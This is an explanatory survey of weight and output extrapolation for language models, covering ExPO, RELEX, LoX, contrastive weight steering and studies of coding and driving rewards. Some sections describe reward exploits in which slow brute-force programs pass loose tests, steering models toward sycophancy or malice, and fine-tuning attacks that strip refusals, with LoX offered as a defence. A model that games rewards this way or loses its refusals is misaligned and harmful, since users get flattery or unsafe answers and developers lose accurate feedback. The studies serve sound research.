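ℓ_new = ℓ0 + s(ℓ1 − ℓ0).

The sampler draws a token from the resulting probabilities, then both models process the longer text and the calculation repeats. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training raised the probability of the first from 50% to 60%. With s = 2, the first token's relative weight is 0.6²/0.5 = 0.72 and the second's is 0.4²/0.5 = 0.32, so the first token's probability becomes 0.72/(0.72 + 0.32) ≈ 69%.

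Extrapolating outputs requires running two models, which roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate each answer. Weight extrapolation produces a single model that takes no more time or memory to run than the original.

### Why extrapolation acts like a weaker KL penalty

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives a precise meaning for extrapolating the outputs of models trained with a KL penalty. The derivation uses the formula behind DPO, in which the best model is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the best model's therefore gives r(x, y)/β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

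If we multiply this difference by s and add it back to the reference model's log-probability, we get

π_s(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(s · r(x, y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β/s)).

This is the best model for the same reward with a penalty of β/s. For a model trained with β = 0.1, s = 2 gives the result for β = 0.05, and s = 0.5 gives the result for β = 0.2. Liu and colleagues write s as λ.

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum, which real runs rarely do. It still holds if r is the reward implied by the model that the run produced, but that reward includes whatever the model learned by accident, such as a preference for long answers. Only this second interpretation applies to the runs of Wang and colleagues, because those runs had no KL penalty and therefore no β to reduce.

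### Whole answers and single tokens

The result is exact for the probabilities of whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time, and output-level extrapolation rescales the probabilities at every token to sum to one. The exact method would rescale only once, across all possible answers, which is impossible in practice because there are too many.

Suppose, for example, that an answer has two tokens, first A or B and then 1 or 2, and that the reference model gives all four answers equal probability. Training makes A1 much more likely and A2 much less likely, but doesn't change the probabilities of B1 and B2.

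| Answer | Reference | Trained | s = 2, whole answers | s = 2, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 25% | 45% | 61% | 49% |
| A2 | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| B1 | 25% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| B2 | 25% | 25% | 19% | 25% |

With a weaker penalty, the model should choose A more often, since only A leads to the best answer. But training left the first token at 50% for A and 50% for B, so the token-by-token method has no difference to amplify there. It raises the probability of A1 only after A has appeared.

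The same problem arises when sampling from a single model. Raising a model's whole-answer probabilities to a power favours its most likely answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that doing this token by token gives a different distribution, which doesn't account for what follows each token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to the scaling factors. The two methods agree only if the product of these factors is the same for every answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the whole-answer version as the token-level version multiplied by a correction for likely continuations. The two versions are the same at the last token.

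*Power-SMC* (2026) corrects for the gap by generating answers token by token and reweighting them as they grow. The same approach should work with two models. In the example, the product of the scaling factors is 1.64 for answers that start with A and 1 for those that start with B. Multiplying the token-by-token probabilities by these products and rescaling once gives the values in the exact column.

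### How weight extrapolation approximates it

Extrapolating weights gives nearly the same outputs if the logits change almost linearly with the weights. Let q be the curvature of a logit along Δθ, meaning its second derivative with respect to s. Ignoring higher-order terms, extrapolating the weights instead of the logits changes the result by

½ · s(s − 1) · q.

The gap is zero at both checkpoints, where the methods must agree. It is 0.375q at s = 1.5, q at s = 2 and about 19q at s = 6.7. Even the slight curvature that Wang and colleagues found during RLVR can therefore matter over a jump as long as RELEX's.

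When the gap is small, ExPO approximates training with a KL penalty of β/(1 + α). For a model trained to its optimum with β = 0.1, α = 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.067. Retraining with that penalty would be a natural baseline for ExPO and would show whether extrapolation does anything besides weakening the penalty. The approximation holds less well for ExPO's shortened runs, which stopped well before the optimum.

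### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the token-by-token approximation by retraining models with different penalties. They first trained a small summarization model with a reward for keeping summaries within a certain length. The extrapolated and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. As the penalty weakened, both over-optimized the reward and their summaries worsened in the same way, since a model can earn this reward by copying part of the text and stopping at the right length.

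They then trained a larger model to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.1, and compared extrapolations up to s = 10 with retrained models. On 1,000 posts, Google's PaLM 2 judged the two kinds of model to be about equally good. But as s increased, a gap grew between them in how often they gave a human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than a rejected one. Models with similar win rates can therefore differ in the probabilities they assign to summaries.

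On the chat model Zephyr 7B, moving past the trained checkpoint barely improved the MT-Bench score. This agrees with ExPO, whose best α for Zephyr beta was only 0.1. Blending the weights of the two checkpoints instead of their logits gave lower scores.

Liu and colleagues also tried a model trained to rewrite lists of arguments without inventing new ones. In their example, s = 2 reduced the invented content, but at s = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. Developers can use the method without deploying such a model by extrapolating outputs to search for a good penalty, then retraining only with the most promising values.

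### Training one model on the extrapolated outputs

Developers can avoid running two models by training a single one to imitate the extrapolated outputs. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. Their earlier model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and their later one was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a version of the earlier model trained further with reinforcement learning. They started from the earlier model and trained it to imitate the extrapolated outputs for 200 steps.

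| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% |
| Later model (DeepScaleR) | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% |
| Imitation, s = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% |
| Imitation, s = 2 | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% |
| Imitation, s = 5 | 31.3% | 27.5% | 84.0% |
| Imitation, s = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% |

At s = 1.5, the largest gain was 9 more correct answers out of 240 on AIME 2024, and the other two scores hardly changed. The two checkpoints differed in answer length as well as accuracy, and increasing s kept shortening the answers after accuracy had started to fall. By s = 10, the model used about half as many tokens as the earlier model but had lost most of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

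Zhu and colleagues also applied the two-model method to chat models trained with DPO, using s = 2. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose from 20.2% to 28.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 25.2% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. The rates fell to 4.5% for two smaller models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper lists identical AlpacaEval results for these two models, so one model's results may be a copying error, but both models also scored lower on the first turn of MT-Bench.

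In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues let the student model learn from its own answers. Their method, ExOPD, scores each token the student writes by how much more likely the trained teacher finds it than the reference model does. It multiplies this score by s and subtracts a KL term that holds the student near the reference. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the teachers were copies trained by reinforcement learning in separate domains, such as mathematics and coding. A single student outperformed all of them with ExOPD, but not with ExPO or ordinary distillation. A scale of s = 1.25 helped, but 1.5 could make training unstable. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) includes ExOPD as a baseline, also with s = 1.25.

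ExOPD's objective covers whole answers, so in principle it could avoid the error from rescaling at every token. In practice, the gradient for each token leaves out that token's effect on later ones, so the student still learns the token-by-token version.

### Conflicting results on reasoning

Wang and colleagues found that output-level extrapolation did better than continuing to train. The first version of their paper reports gains of up to 3%, and the revised version reports a 4.2% advantage over late-stage training. When Wei and colleagues compared five extrapolation methods, however, output-level extrapolation had the lowest MATH score on all three models, at 64.9%, 79.2% and 81.8%. Applying the same linear extrapolation to the weights gave scores 3.6 to 5.5 points higher.

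The logit forecasts of step 500 even scored below RELEX's weight forecasts of step 100, just past the observation window. Extrapolating the logits that far may therefore have lowered accuracy instead of raising it. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | already trained to reason | base models |
| Purpose | go past the range where training was stable | predict step 500 from the first 75 or 100 steps |
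| KL penalty | none | 0.001 |
| Compared with | late training, which had begun to degrade | a full run that had levelled off |
| Generating answers | sampling, up to 32,768 tokens | smallest model: most likely token each time, up to 4,000 tokens; others: sampling, up to 16,000 |

The results conflict partly because they were measured against different training runs. Wang and colleagues attribute their gain to avoiding the damage of late training, which can make a model overfit and its outputs less varied. Wei and colleagues' runs had levelled off without declining, so they were harder to beat.

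Distance probably matters more, since Wei and colleagues' forecasts needed s of at least 5. In Zhu and colleagues' imitation experiment, which used the same starting model as Wang and colleagues, s = 1.5 helped but s = 5 did harm.

One reason may be that extrapolation can make rare tokens far too likely. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, perhaps by accident, while a sensible alternative stays at 90%. At s = 2, the rare token's relative weight is 0.001, against 0.9 for the alternative. At s = 6.7, it is about 50, so the sampler would almost always choose the rare token.

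Weight extrapolation covered the same distance with much less damage, so distance alone can't explain why logit extrapolation did worse. The network's nonlinear layers may limit how far a single logit can rise when the weights change, whereas the logit formula has no such limit.

The way the models generated answers may also have contributed. When a model always picks the most likely token, extrapolation can help only by changing which token ranks first, while with sampling it can also help by making the model more confident. But this can't be the main cause, because the two larger models used sampling and output-level extrapolation still came last. Wei and colleagues could test the effect of distance by extrapolating the logits of late checkpoints from their own runs at s = 1.25, 1.5 and 2.

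## Extrapolating towards safety or away from a reward exploit

ExPO and RELEX extend whatever a training run changed. Developers can also choose a behaviour to strengthen or remove and make two checkpoints whose weight difference mostly reflects that behaviour. Researchers have tried this with refusals of harmful requests, slow computer programs, sycophancy and simulated dangerous driving.

### LoX: strengthening refusals before release

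Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune private models. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusals more resistant to later fine-tuning by extrapolating a model's safety training before its release.

They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. The trained model gave no harmful answers to 100 test requests, so extrapolation could not improve that score. They extrapolated to move the model further from the point where it stops refusing harmful requests, so that later fine-tuning would have more to undo.

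LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, splits each matrix's weight difference ΔW into patterns by SVD and extrapolates only the strongest:

W_new = W_base + ΔW + α·P_k(ΔW),

where P_k(ΔW) keeps the k strongest patterns. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, those six become 2.25 times as large as DPO made them, and the rest stay the same. If k covers every pattern, the formula is the same as ExPO's.

To choose k, Perin and colleagues rebuilt the trained model from the base weights and only the k strongest patterns, trying values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. They picked the smallest k that kept the harmful-answer rate within one percentage point of the full model's, which was six for the main model and three for the others. The choice is slightly noisy because another language model graded the answers, and its grades can vary.

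### Refusals after later fine-tuning

Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and extrapolated models on five datasets. GPT-4o mini graded the models' answers to the 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5, the worst grade, counted as harmful. The researchers also tested SafeInst, a defence that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Data for later fine-tuning | No defence | LoX | SafeInst |
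|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| A few examples that change the model's role | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| A small set of harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX lowered the rate in every row. SafeInst did better on three of the five datasets and equally well on mathematics, but it hardly helped against the harmful examples, where LoX worked well. SafeInst also works only if the person doing the fine-tuning agrees to include the safety examples, which an attacker would not do. The developer can apply LoX before releasing the model, without that person's cooperation.

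A fall from 52% to 7% is too large to be explained by chance in grading 100 answers, but results can also vary between fine-tuning runs. Perin and colleagues repeated the role-changing test three times because its results varied so much, and the rates with LoX were 12%, 38% and 77%. For mathematics, they report 33%, 47% and 53% in different parts of the paper for a model with less safety training and no defence.

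LoX was less reliable on other models:

| Model and number of DPO examples | Mathematics | Alpaca | Role-changing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Mistral 7B, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |

Each arrow points from the rate without LoX to the rate with it. On Alpaca, LoX lowered the Mistral models' rates by only three points, so they still gave harmful answers to 77% and 66% of the requests. The Mistral model with more safety training produced nonsense at larger values of α, so Perin and colleagues reduced α to 0.5 for it.

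Heavier fine-tuning weakened the protection. After longer training on Dolly at higher learning rates, the most helpful model that started from LoX gave harmful answers to 33% of requests, compared with 60% for the most helpful model without it. When models were fine-tuned on mathematics at the highest learning rate, LoX made no difference after one or six passes through the data and was worse than no defence after two.

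### Answer quality and the number of patterns

A model that writes gibberish gives no harmful answers, so a low rate of harmful answers can come from a broken model. With α = 1.25, the LoX model answered some harmful requests with a single word, such as "No". With α = 1.5, its answers stopped making sense. Full-rank extrapolation, which enlarges every pattern, already produced broken answers at α = 1.25.

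Perin and colleagues graded the quality of the models' answers from 1 to 5 before any later fine-tuning:

| Quality | DPO model | LoX, α = 1.25 | Full rank, α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.08 | 1.79 | 1.53 |
| Clarity | 2.16 | 2.09 | 1.80 |
| Factuality | 2.50 | 2.33 | 1.93 |
| Depth | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.35 |
| Engagement | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.62 |

LoX lowered helpfulness by about 0.3 points, and full-rank extrapolation lowered it by almost twice as much. Fine-tuning the model for a task may remove much of the loss. After training on Dolly, the LoX model scored 2.23 for helpfulness, slightly above the 2.07 of the model without LoX. A developer who released the extrapolated model without fine-tuning it would still be releasing a worse assistant. Perin and colleagues do not report how often the extrapolated model refused harmless requests, though strengthening refusals would probably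 make it do so more often.

They think full-rank extrapolation breaks sooner because the weaker patterns are mostly noise. But full-rank extrapolation also moves the weights much further at the same α. The ten strongest patterns make up about 39% of the norm of a typical matrix's change, so the six that LoX uses make up less. At α = 1.25, LoX therefore moves the weights by at most 0.48 times the length of the original change, compared with 1.25 times for full-rank extrapolation.

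When the methods move the weights a similar distance, the results are mixed. On the role-changing test, full-rank extrapolation with α = 0.5 gave a harmful-answer rate of 51%, not clearly different from LoX's 42%, given how much LoX's runs varied. But enlarging the 100 strongest patterns with α = 1 moved the weights only slightly further (about 0.61 times the original change) and brought the rate down to 7%. So leaving out the weaker patterns probably helps, but six patterns were too few for this test, although six worked best on Alpaca.

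A small step, which a developer might choose as a precaution, could also make the model easier to corrupt than no step at all. With six patterns and α = 0.5, the rate on the role-changing test rose from 84% to 98%, and it fell below 84% only at α = 1.

To explain why LoX works, Perin and colleagues mapped how the rate of harmful answers changed as the trained model's weights moved in the extrapolation direction and the direction of later fine-tuning. The trained model was close to the edge of the region where models refuse. Extrapolation moved it further inside, so fine-tuning could then move it about as far without taking it out of that region. They also note that after fine-tuning, the strongest safety patterns held a larger share of the LoX model's weight change. This is weaker evidence because LoX enlarges those patterns by design, so their share would probably rise even if they had nothing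 to do with safety.

### Loose and strict tests for computer programs

LoX strengthens a behaviour that training was meant to produce, whereas Zheng, Chambon and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory used extrapolation to weaken a behaviour that a flawed reward encourages. In competitive programming, a program must give the right answer within time and memory limits. A simple program that tries every possibility may pass tests with small inputs but take far too long on large ones. If the reward uses only tests with small inputs, such programs get full credit, and training does little to encourage faster methods.

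The researchers varied how easy the reward was to exploit by changing which tests it included. The loosest version used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, four others raised that limit in steps to a million, and the strictest used every test. The model received 1 if its program passed all the included tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a separate model with each reward, starting from the same SFT checkpoint, and evaluated all of them with the full set of tests.

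The experiment compared three 32-billion-parameter models trained using tests limited to 1,000 characters with three trained using a stricter reward that included every test. On hard problems, the stricter reward cut the average share of programs that ran out of time or memory from 17.3% to 8.7%, but raised the share with wrong answers or crashes from 37.5% to 49.0%. The solve rate across all difficulties barely changed, at 61.7% and 61.6%.

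Some programs in the slow category were also wrong. When the researchers gave them 100 times as long to run, only 16% to 40% passed every test. The researchers then asked another language model to judge the unresolved cases and reclassified between 5% and 32% of the slow programs as wrong, but the trade-off remained.

One problem is to find where horizontal bars come to rest as they fall through a grid. The loose model solved it in all five attempts, while the strict model gave a wrong answer in all five. In one attempt, the loose model gave up on several shortcuts and simulated the fall step by step.

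### Extrapolating past the strict model

Blends of the loose model (s = 0) and the strict one (s = 1) had the same trade-off as the separately trained models, and extrapolating in either direction continued it. Past the strict model (s > 1), the share of slow programs kept falling and the share of wrong ones kept rising. The opposite happened past the loose model (s < 0).

For the 32-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while it worked, the solve rate stayed nearly flat from s = −0.5 to s = 1.5. Further out, the model ran out of tokens more often before it produced a usable program, and the solve rate fell. Models that could use a whole computer terminal followed the pattern most closely. Models that only reasoned had more scattered results and broke down sooner.

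The usable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model, especially when extrapolating past the loose end. It was also narrower on hard problems than on medium ones. The smaller model showed the trade-off between slow and wrong programs even on medium problems, while the larger model showed it only on hard ones. The trade-off seems to arise when problems are near the limit of what a model can do.

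On 141 problems that both the strict model and the extrapolated model at s = 2 solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). Where the strict model's program took over a second, the speedup was 1.30. Another language model compared the faster programs with the strict model's and attributed about 48% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures.

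That speed test doesn't show that s = 2 is a good setting. That value is outside the stable range, and the comparison leaves out every problem that the extrapolated model failed to solve. A developer would have to weigh somewhat faster programs against more wrong ones.

The model also solves different problems at different positions along the line, even though its solve rate stays steady. Of 123 hard problems, every model along the line solved 24.4%, only some solved 47.2%, and none solved 28.5%. Neighbouring models shared more than 80% of their solved problems, but those furthest apart shared only about 55%. Some of this is luck, since each model had ten attempts per problem, and repeating the test with a single model would show how much. But luck alone would not make the overlap shrink steadily with distance.

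Developers can use this variety by spreading their attempts over several models. The best single model solved 66 of the hard problems. Models between the two endpoints together solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised this to 88. With a fixed total of 250 attempts per problem, a mix of five models solved 3.3% more than the best single one, although the researchers chose the mix using the same problems.

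### Why the trade-off remains

Extrapolation let the researchers choose a balance between slow and wrong programs, but it did not help the model avoid both. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests produced models with the same trade-off. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues point out that the partial-credit reward is the average of the six rewards they had already used, so it adds no information about why a program failed.

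Giving the model its failed programs during training, with statistics on which tests had failed and why, worked better. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this reduced both kinds of failure and raised the overall solve rate to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for a model that had extra attempts but no feedback. The gains were smaller and less consistent in other settings.

The method also requires training an extra, loose model that nobody would want to deploy, just to subtract it. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, one run took 256 GPUs about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 GPU hours. Extrapolation here gives more control over a behaviour but uses more compute than training the strict model alone.

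The weight difference between the coding models was spread over many patterns, with the ten strongest accounting for only 10% to 19% of the squared change in a layer. The safety training in LoX was about as spread out by this measure, since squaring its 39% gives about 15%. Six patterns were still enough to preserve refusals in LoX, so a small part of a widespread change can be enough for one behaviour. Nobody ran the same test on the coding models, but swapping layers between them gave a similar result. The middle half of the layers accounted for the whole shift between slow and wrong programs, even though training had changed nearly all layers by similar amounts.

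### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger, in work for ICLR 2026, created a direction for a personality trait by fine-tuning a model twice, in opposite ways. For sycophancy, they first instructed a model to flatter and agree with users, and collected its answers to simple questions. They then collected answers under the opposite instruction. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set with the instructions removed, so that the copies had to learn the behaviour itself. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies, the steered model is

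θ_new = θ* + λ(θ₊ − θ₋),

where θ* is the original model or another model fine-tuned from it. A negative λ steers away from the trait.

Subtracting one copy from the other removes what both learned. Suppose fine-tuning changed the first copy by c + u and the second by c − u. Here c is the shared part, such as a habit of writing short answers, and u is the part that differs. The difference between the copies is 2u. A single task vector, as used by Ilharco and colleagues, would also contain c.

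Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the network's internal signals while it generates text. They used the same narrow sets of answers for both methods. On questions unlike those in the training data, weight steering changed sycophancy more. The difference was largest in the content of the answers rather than their tone.

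They also tried undoing sycophancy that a model had learned by accident. They trained the model on a simple arithmetic task in which the user's suggested answer was always correct, then tested it with suggestions that were always wrong. Steering the weights away from sycophancy again worked better than steering the activations.

Fierro and Roger also trained a model to answer school mathematics problems without ever refusing, then tested it on harmful questions written in the style of such problems. They tried to restore refusals using only a narrow set of obviously harmful questions. Weight steering with this set worked, but activation steering did not. Mixing refusals of these questions into the mathematics training also carried over surprisingly well to the test questions, so a developer who controls the training may not need steering.

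When models were steered towards malicious choices, activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about ethics. When the models reasoned before answering, activation steering also more often led to a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. The results depended a lot on the format of the questions.

The advantage over activation steering is promising but tentative, because Fierro and Roger tested only one main method of activation steering, on fairly simple tasks. They also checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to long answers or to other forms of honesty. Because the training data comes from instructions written by people, the direction may include only the kinds of bad behaviour that people already recognize. Developers can also use such directions to monitor training without changing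 the model.

### Extending a line or adding task vectors

Results from simulated driving show that how researchers use a weight difference can matter as much as where it comes from. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* starts with a model that predicts how cars move and fine-tunes two copies to control a car in tests of self-driving software. One copy's reward put a weight of 0.9 on causing dangerous situations and 0.1 on realistic movement, and the other's reversed these weights. Blending the copies gave smooth control over the balance between danger and realism. When the tested car simply repeated a recorded route, the share of scenarios with a collision rose from 16% at the realistic end to 76% at the dangerous end.

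They then tried two ways of going beyond the dangerous model. Let a be its change from the original model θ* and b the realistic model's change. Extending the line between the two gives

θ* + a + α(a − b),

while adding the dangerous model's task vector again gives

θ* + a + αa.

Extending the line made the models unstable quickly, and their reward dropped sharply. Adding the task vector was much more stable. It made the driving more dangerous but less realistic, so here too extrapolation mostly traded one goal for another.

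The formulas differ only by −αb, so subtracting what the realistic model had learned probably caused the damage. A longer step is unlikely to be the main reason, because the angle between a and b was less than 90 degrees, so a − b was probably not much longer than a.

In terms of the shared part c and the differing part u, the extended line gives θ* + c + (1 + 2α)u, and the task vector gives θ* + (1 + α)c + (1 + α)u. Both driving models had learned to stay on the road, so that ability is part of c. Adding the task vector strengthens it along with the dangerous behaviour. Extending the line strengthens only u, which may eventually overwhelm the ability to stay on the road. But strengthening u alone doesn't always cause such a failure, because contrastive weight steering leaves out c and still works, at least for moderate changes to a model that already behaves well.

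### What separates success from failure

The code and driving studies both extended a line between sibling models, with very different results.

| Sibling models | Difference in training | Beyond the endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Code, 32 billion parameters | which tests the reward included | solve rate steady to s = 1.5 |
| Code, 7 billion parameters | which tests the reward included | similar, but over a narrower range |
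| Code, 7 billion parameters | reward for one attempt or the best of eight | little benefit, and worse by s = 1.5 |
| Driving | reward weights reversed | reward fell sharply |

All four pairs shared a starting point, so sharing one is not enough to guarantee success. The sibling chat models that ExPO failed to improve also shared a base.

When models differ in only one controlled way, the result of extrapolating from them is easier to interpret, because a developer knows what the direction is supposed to change. Extrapolation may also work better. The coding models with rewards for one attempt or eight differed in training length as well as reward, and extrapolating between them helped little. But a controlled difference isn't enough, since extrapolation also failed for the driving models, which differed only in their reward weights.

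Scale could explain why the larger coding model had a wider stable range than the smaller one. But the two also came from different model families and had different fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and two models are too few to separate these effects. A driving model is too different from a language model to settle the question.

Another likely factor is how far the weights moved during training. With the optimizers used in these studies, a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step. The 32-billion-parameter coding model trained for at most 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00000014, so a typical weight could move by about 0.001. The driving models trained for 200 passes through 370 scenarios, one at a time, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Over those 74,000 steps, a typical weight could move by about 0.74, several hundred times as far. Real movements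 would be much smaller than these limits, and the networks' weights may differ in size, but the driving models probably moved much further from their common starting point than the coding model did from its own.

The distance the weights moved in training would not explain the 7-billion-parameter coding model's narrower range, since that model trained at the same learning rate for fewer steps. Its size or model family may matter.

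The coding models could help separate these explanations. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues have the SFT checkpoint as well as the loose and strict models, so they could add the strict model's task vector and compare the result with extending the line by the same distance. If both worked equally well, the failure in driving would more likely come from how far the driving models had moved than from subtracting a sibling.

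## How far the weights can move before the prediction fails

Extrapolation stops working at some distance from the checkpoints, and either curvature or noise can cause this. Because of curvature, the score may rise more and more slowly, level off and then fall, even if the direction is exactly right. Noise is the part of the weight difference Δθ that comes from the particular examples a run saw, and extrapolation enlarges it as much as the rest. A better estimate of the direction reduces the noise but not the curvature.

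### Curvature along the line

Let G(s) be the gain in score over the earlier checkpoint at ratio s. The first-order argument for ExPO assumes that the gain grows in proportion to s. The simplest correction adds a squared term:

G(s) = gs − cs²/2.

Here g is the slope at the start and c is how quickly the slope falls. The gain peaks at s = g/c and returns to zero at twice that distance.

In principle, a developer can estimate g and c without extrapolating, from the trained model and a halfway blend. Suppose training raised the score by 1.00 and the blend gained 0.55. Then g = 1.2 and c = 0.4, which puts the peak at s = 3. If the blend had gained 0.03 less, or 0.52, the predicted peak would be more than twice as far out, at s = 6.75, and at 0.50 there would be no peak.

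Benchmarks are rarely that precise. In the 20% DPO run, training raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.2 points, and 3% of that gain is about 0.13 points, while such win rates often have a standard error of around a point. Blends can therefore show that a direction is good, but they give a poor estimate of the limit.

A model beyond the trained checkpoint is much more informative. At s = 2, the two curves in the example predict gains of 1.60 and 1.84, a difference eight times as large as at the midpoint. Finding the limit therefore requires building and testing some extrapolated models.

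### Noise in the weight difference

If training is a steady drift plus random steps, as the random-walk comparison suggested for RLVR, training s times as long multiplies the noise by only √s. Extrapolating the same distance multiplies it by s, so the extrapolated model has √s times as much noise as a model actually trained for that long. At s = 9, the best setting for ExPO's 10% run, it has three times as much. If the damage grows with the square of the noise, as it usually does for small changes, the extrapolated model suffers nine times as much damage.

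RELEX's rank-1 projection may help by discarding movement outside the strongest direction. Wei and colleagues compared it with fitting a separate line to every weight, using the smallest model and a 75-step window. The projection scored higher at all five target steps, by 0.4, 1.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 points from step 100 to step 500. Keeping five or ten directions instead of one removed most or all of this advantage. The advantage shows no clear trend with distance, although it should grow if amplified noise explained the difference.

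The projection can't remove all the noise, because even in a pure random walk, the strongest direction contains most of the variation. It may also discard something useful, such as a small change that makes the model refuse a rare kind of request.

If the noise accumulates from step to step, saving more checkpoints within the same window doesn't help much, because the difference between the first and last checkpoints already contains all the window's information about a steady drift. A longer window helps because it lowers the ratio s needed to reach a given step. Averaging the weight differences from two runs with different random seeds would halve the variance of the noise, but the second run would use up much of the compute that extrapolation is meant to save.

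### Measured peaks and collapses

Zheng and colleagues plotted reward and answer length against α for the three shortened DPO runs. As α increased, reward rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, while answers became abnormally long because the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop.

Performance falls faster past the best α than the curvature formula allows, so a value slightly above the best one can lose the whole gain. The formula gives a parabola, which is symmetric, so the gain should disappear no faster than it built up. In the 20% run, α = 2.5 scored best, followed by 2, 3 and 1. A parabola with that ordering peaks between 2.25 and 2.5, so the gain from extrapolation should last until α is at least 4.5. But the model was already worse than the ordinary DPO model at α = 4. In the 40% run, the gain should have lasted until at least α = 0.9, but it was gone by 0.6.

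Lin and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they extrapolated from pretrained models through SFT checkpoints. But for four of their checkpoints, every strength they tried up to α = 0.5 improved the average score, so they didn't extrapolate those far enough to do harm.

In RLVR, Wang and colleagues used the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at steps 0 and 300 to predict its weights at increasingly distant steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked near step 900 (s = 3) and then fell, even though ordinary training was still improving the model at that stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with the length of the projection. A training path that bends after step 300 would also produce this pattern.

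Wei and colleagues give the most detailed measurements. They used RELEX to project three models as far as step 1,000, twice the length of the real runs. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Model (score after full training) | Window | s at step 1,000 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (71.5) | 50 steps | 20 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | 75 steps | 13.3 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 68.4 |
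| | 100 steps | 10 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| | 125 steps | 8 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 4B (85.5) | 50 steps | 20 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | 75 steps | 13.3 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 73.6 |
| | 100 steps | 10 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 61.3 |
| | 125 steps | 8 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 8B (88.5) | 50 steps | 20 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | 75 steps | 13.3 | 87.0 | 78.3 | 50.4 |
| | 100 steps | 10 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 82.4 |
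| | 125 steps | 8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

The paper's abstract gives a projection from the first 50 steps to step 1,000 as an example of continued improvement. But when extrapolated from those 50 steps, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500. The largest model fell to 22.7%, below the 73.9% it scored before reinforcement learning.

Longer windows greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results, as the noise explanation predicts. But they made the 4-billion-parameter model's results worse, which noise can't explain, because a longer window should give a cleaner estimate of the drift. Perhaps the later steps turned this model in a direction where extrapolation works only over a short distance. The limit on s also varies by model. At s = 8, the smallest model matched full training, while the 4-billion-parameter model had lost about 35 points.

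Wei and colleagues suggest monitoring how much the strongest direction shifts during training and choosing the window accordingly. They have not tested this.

### How far the ExPO models travelled

An α of 8 is a smaller move than it sounds because it started from a very short run. If every training step moves the weights equally far, their total distance from the SFT checkpoint, measured in full training runs, is (1 + α) times the share of training completed. The last column applies the drift-and-noise model to the same settings.

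| Share of training | Best α | Total distance, in full runs | Noise, relative to the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These figures are illustrative, because Zheng and colleagues published the size of the weight change only for the full run, and real training may not move the weights the same distance at each step. If the figures are roughly right, the weights in the three shortened runs had still moved less far after extrapolation than full training would have moved them.

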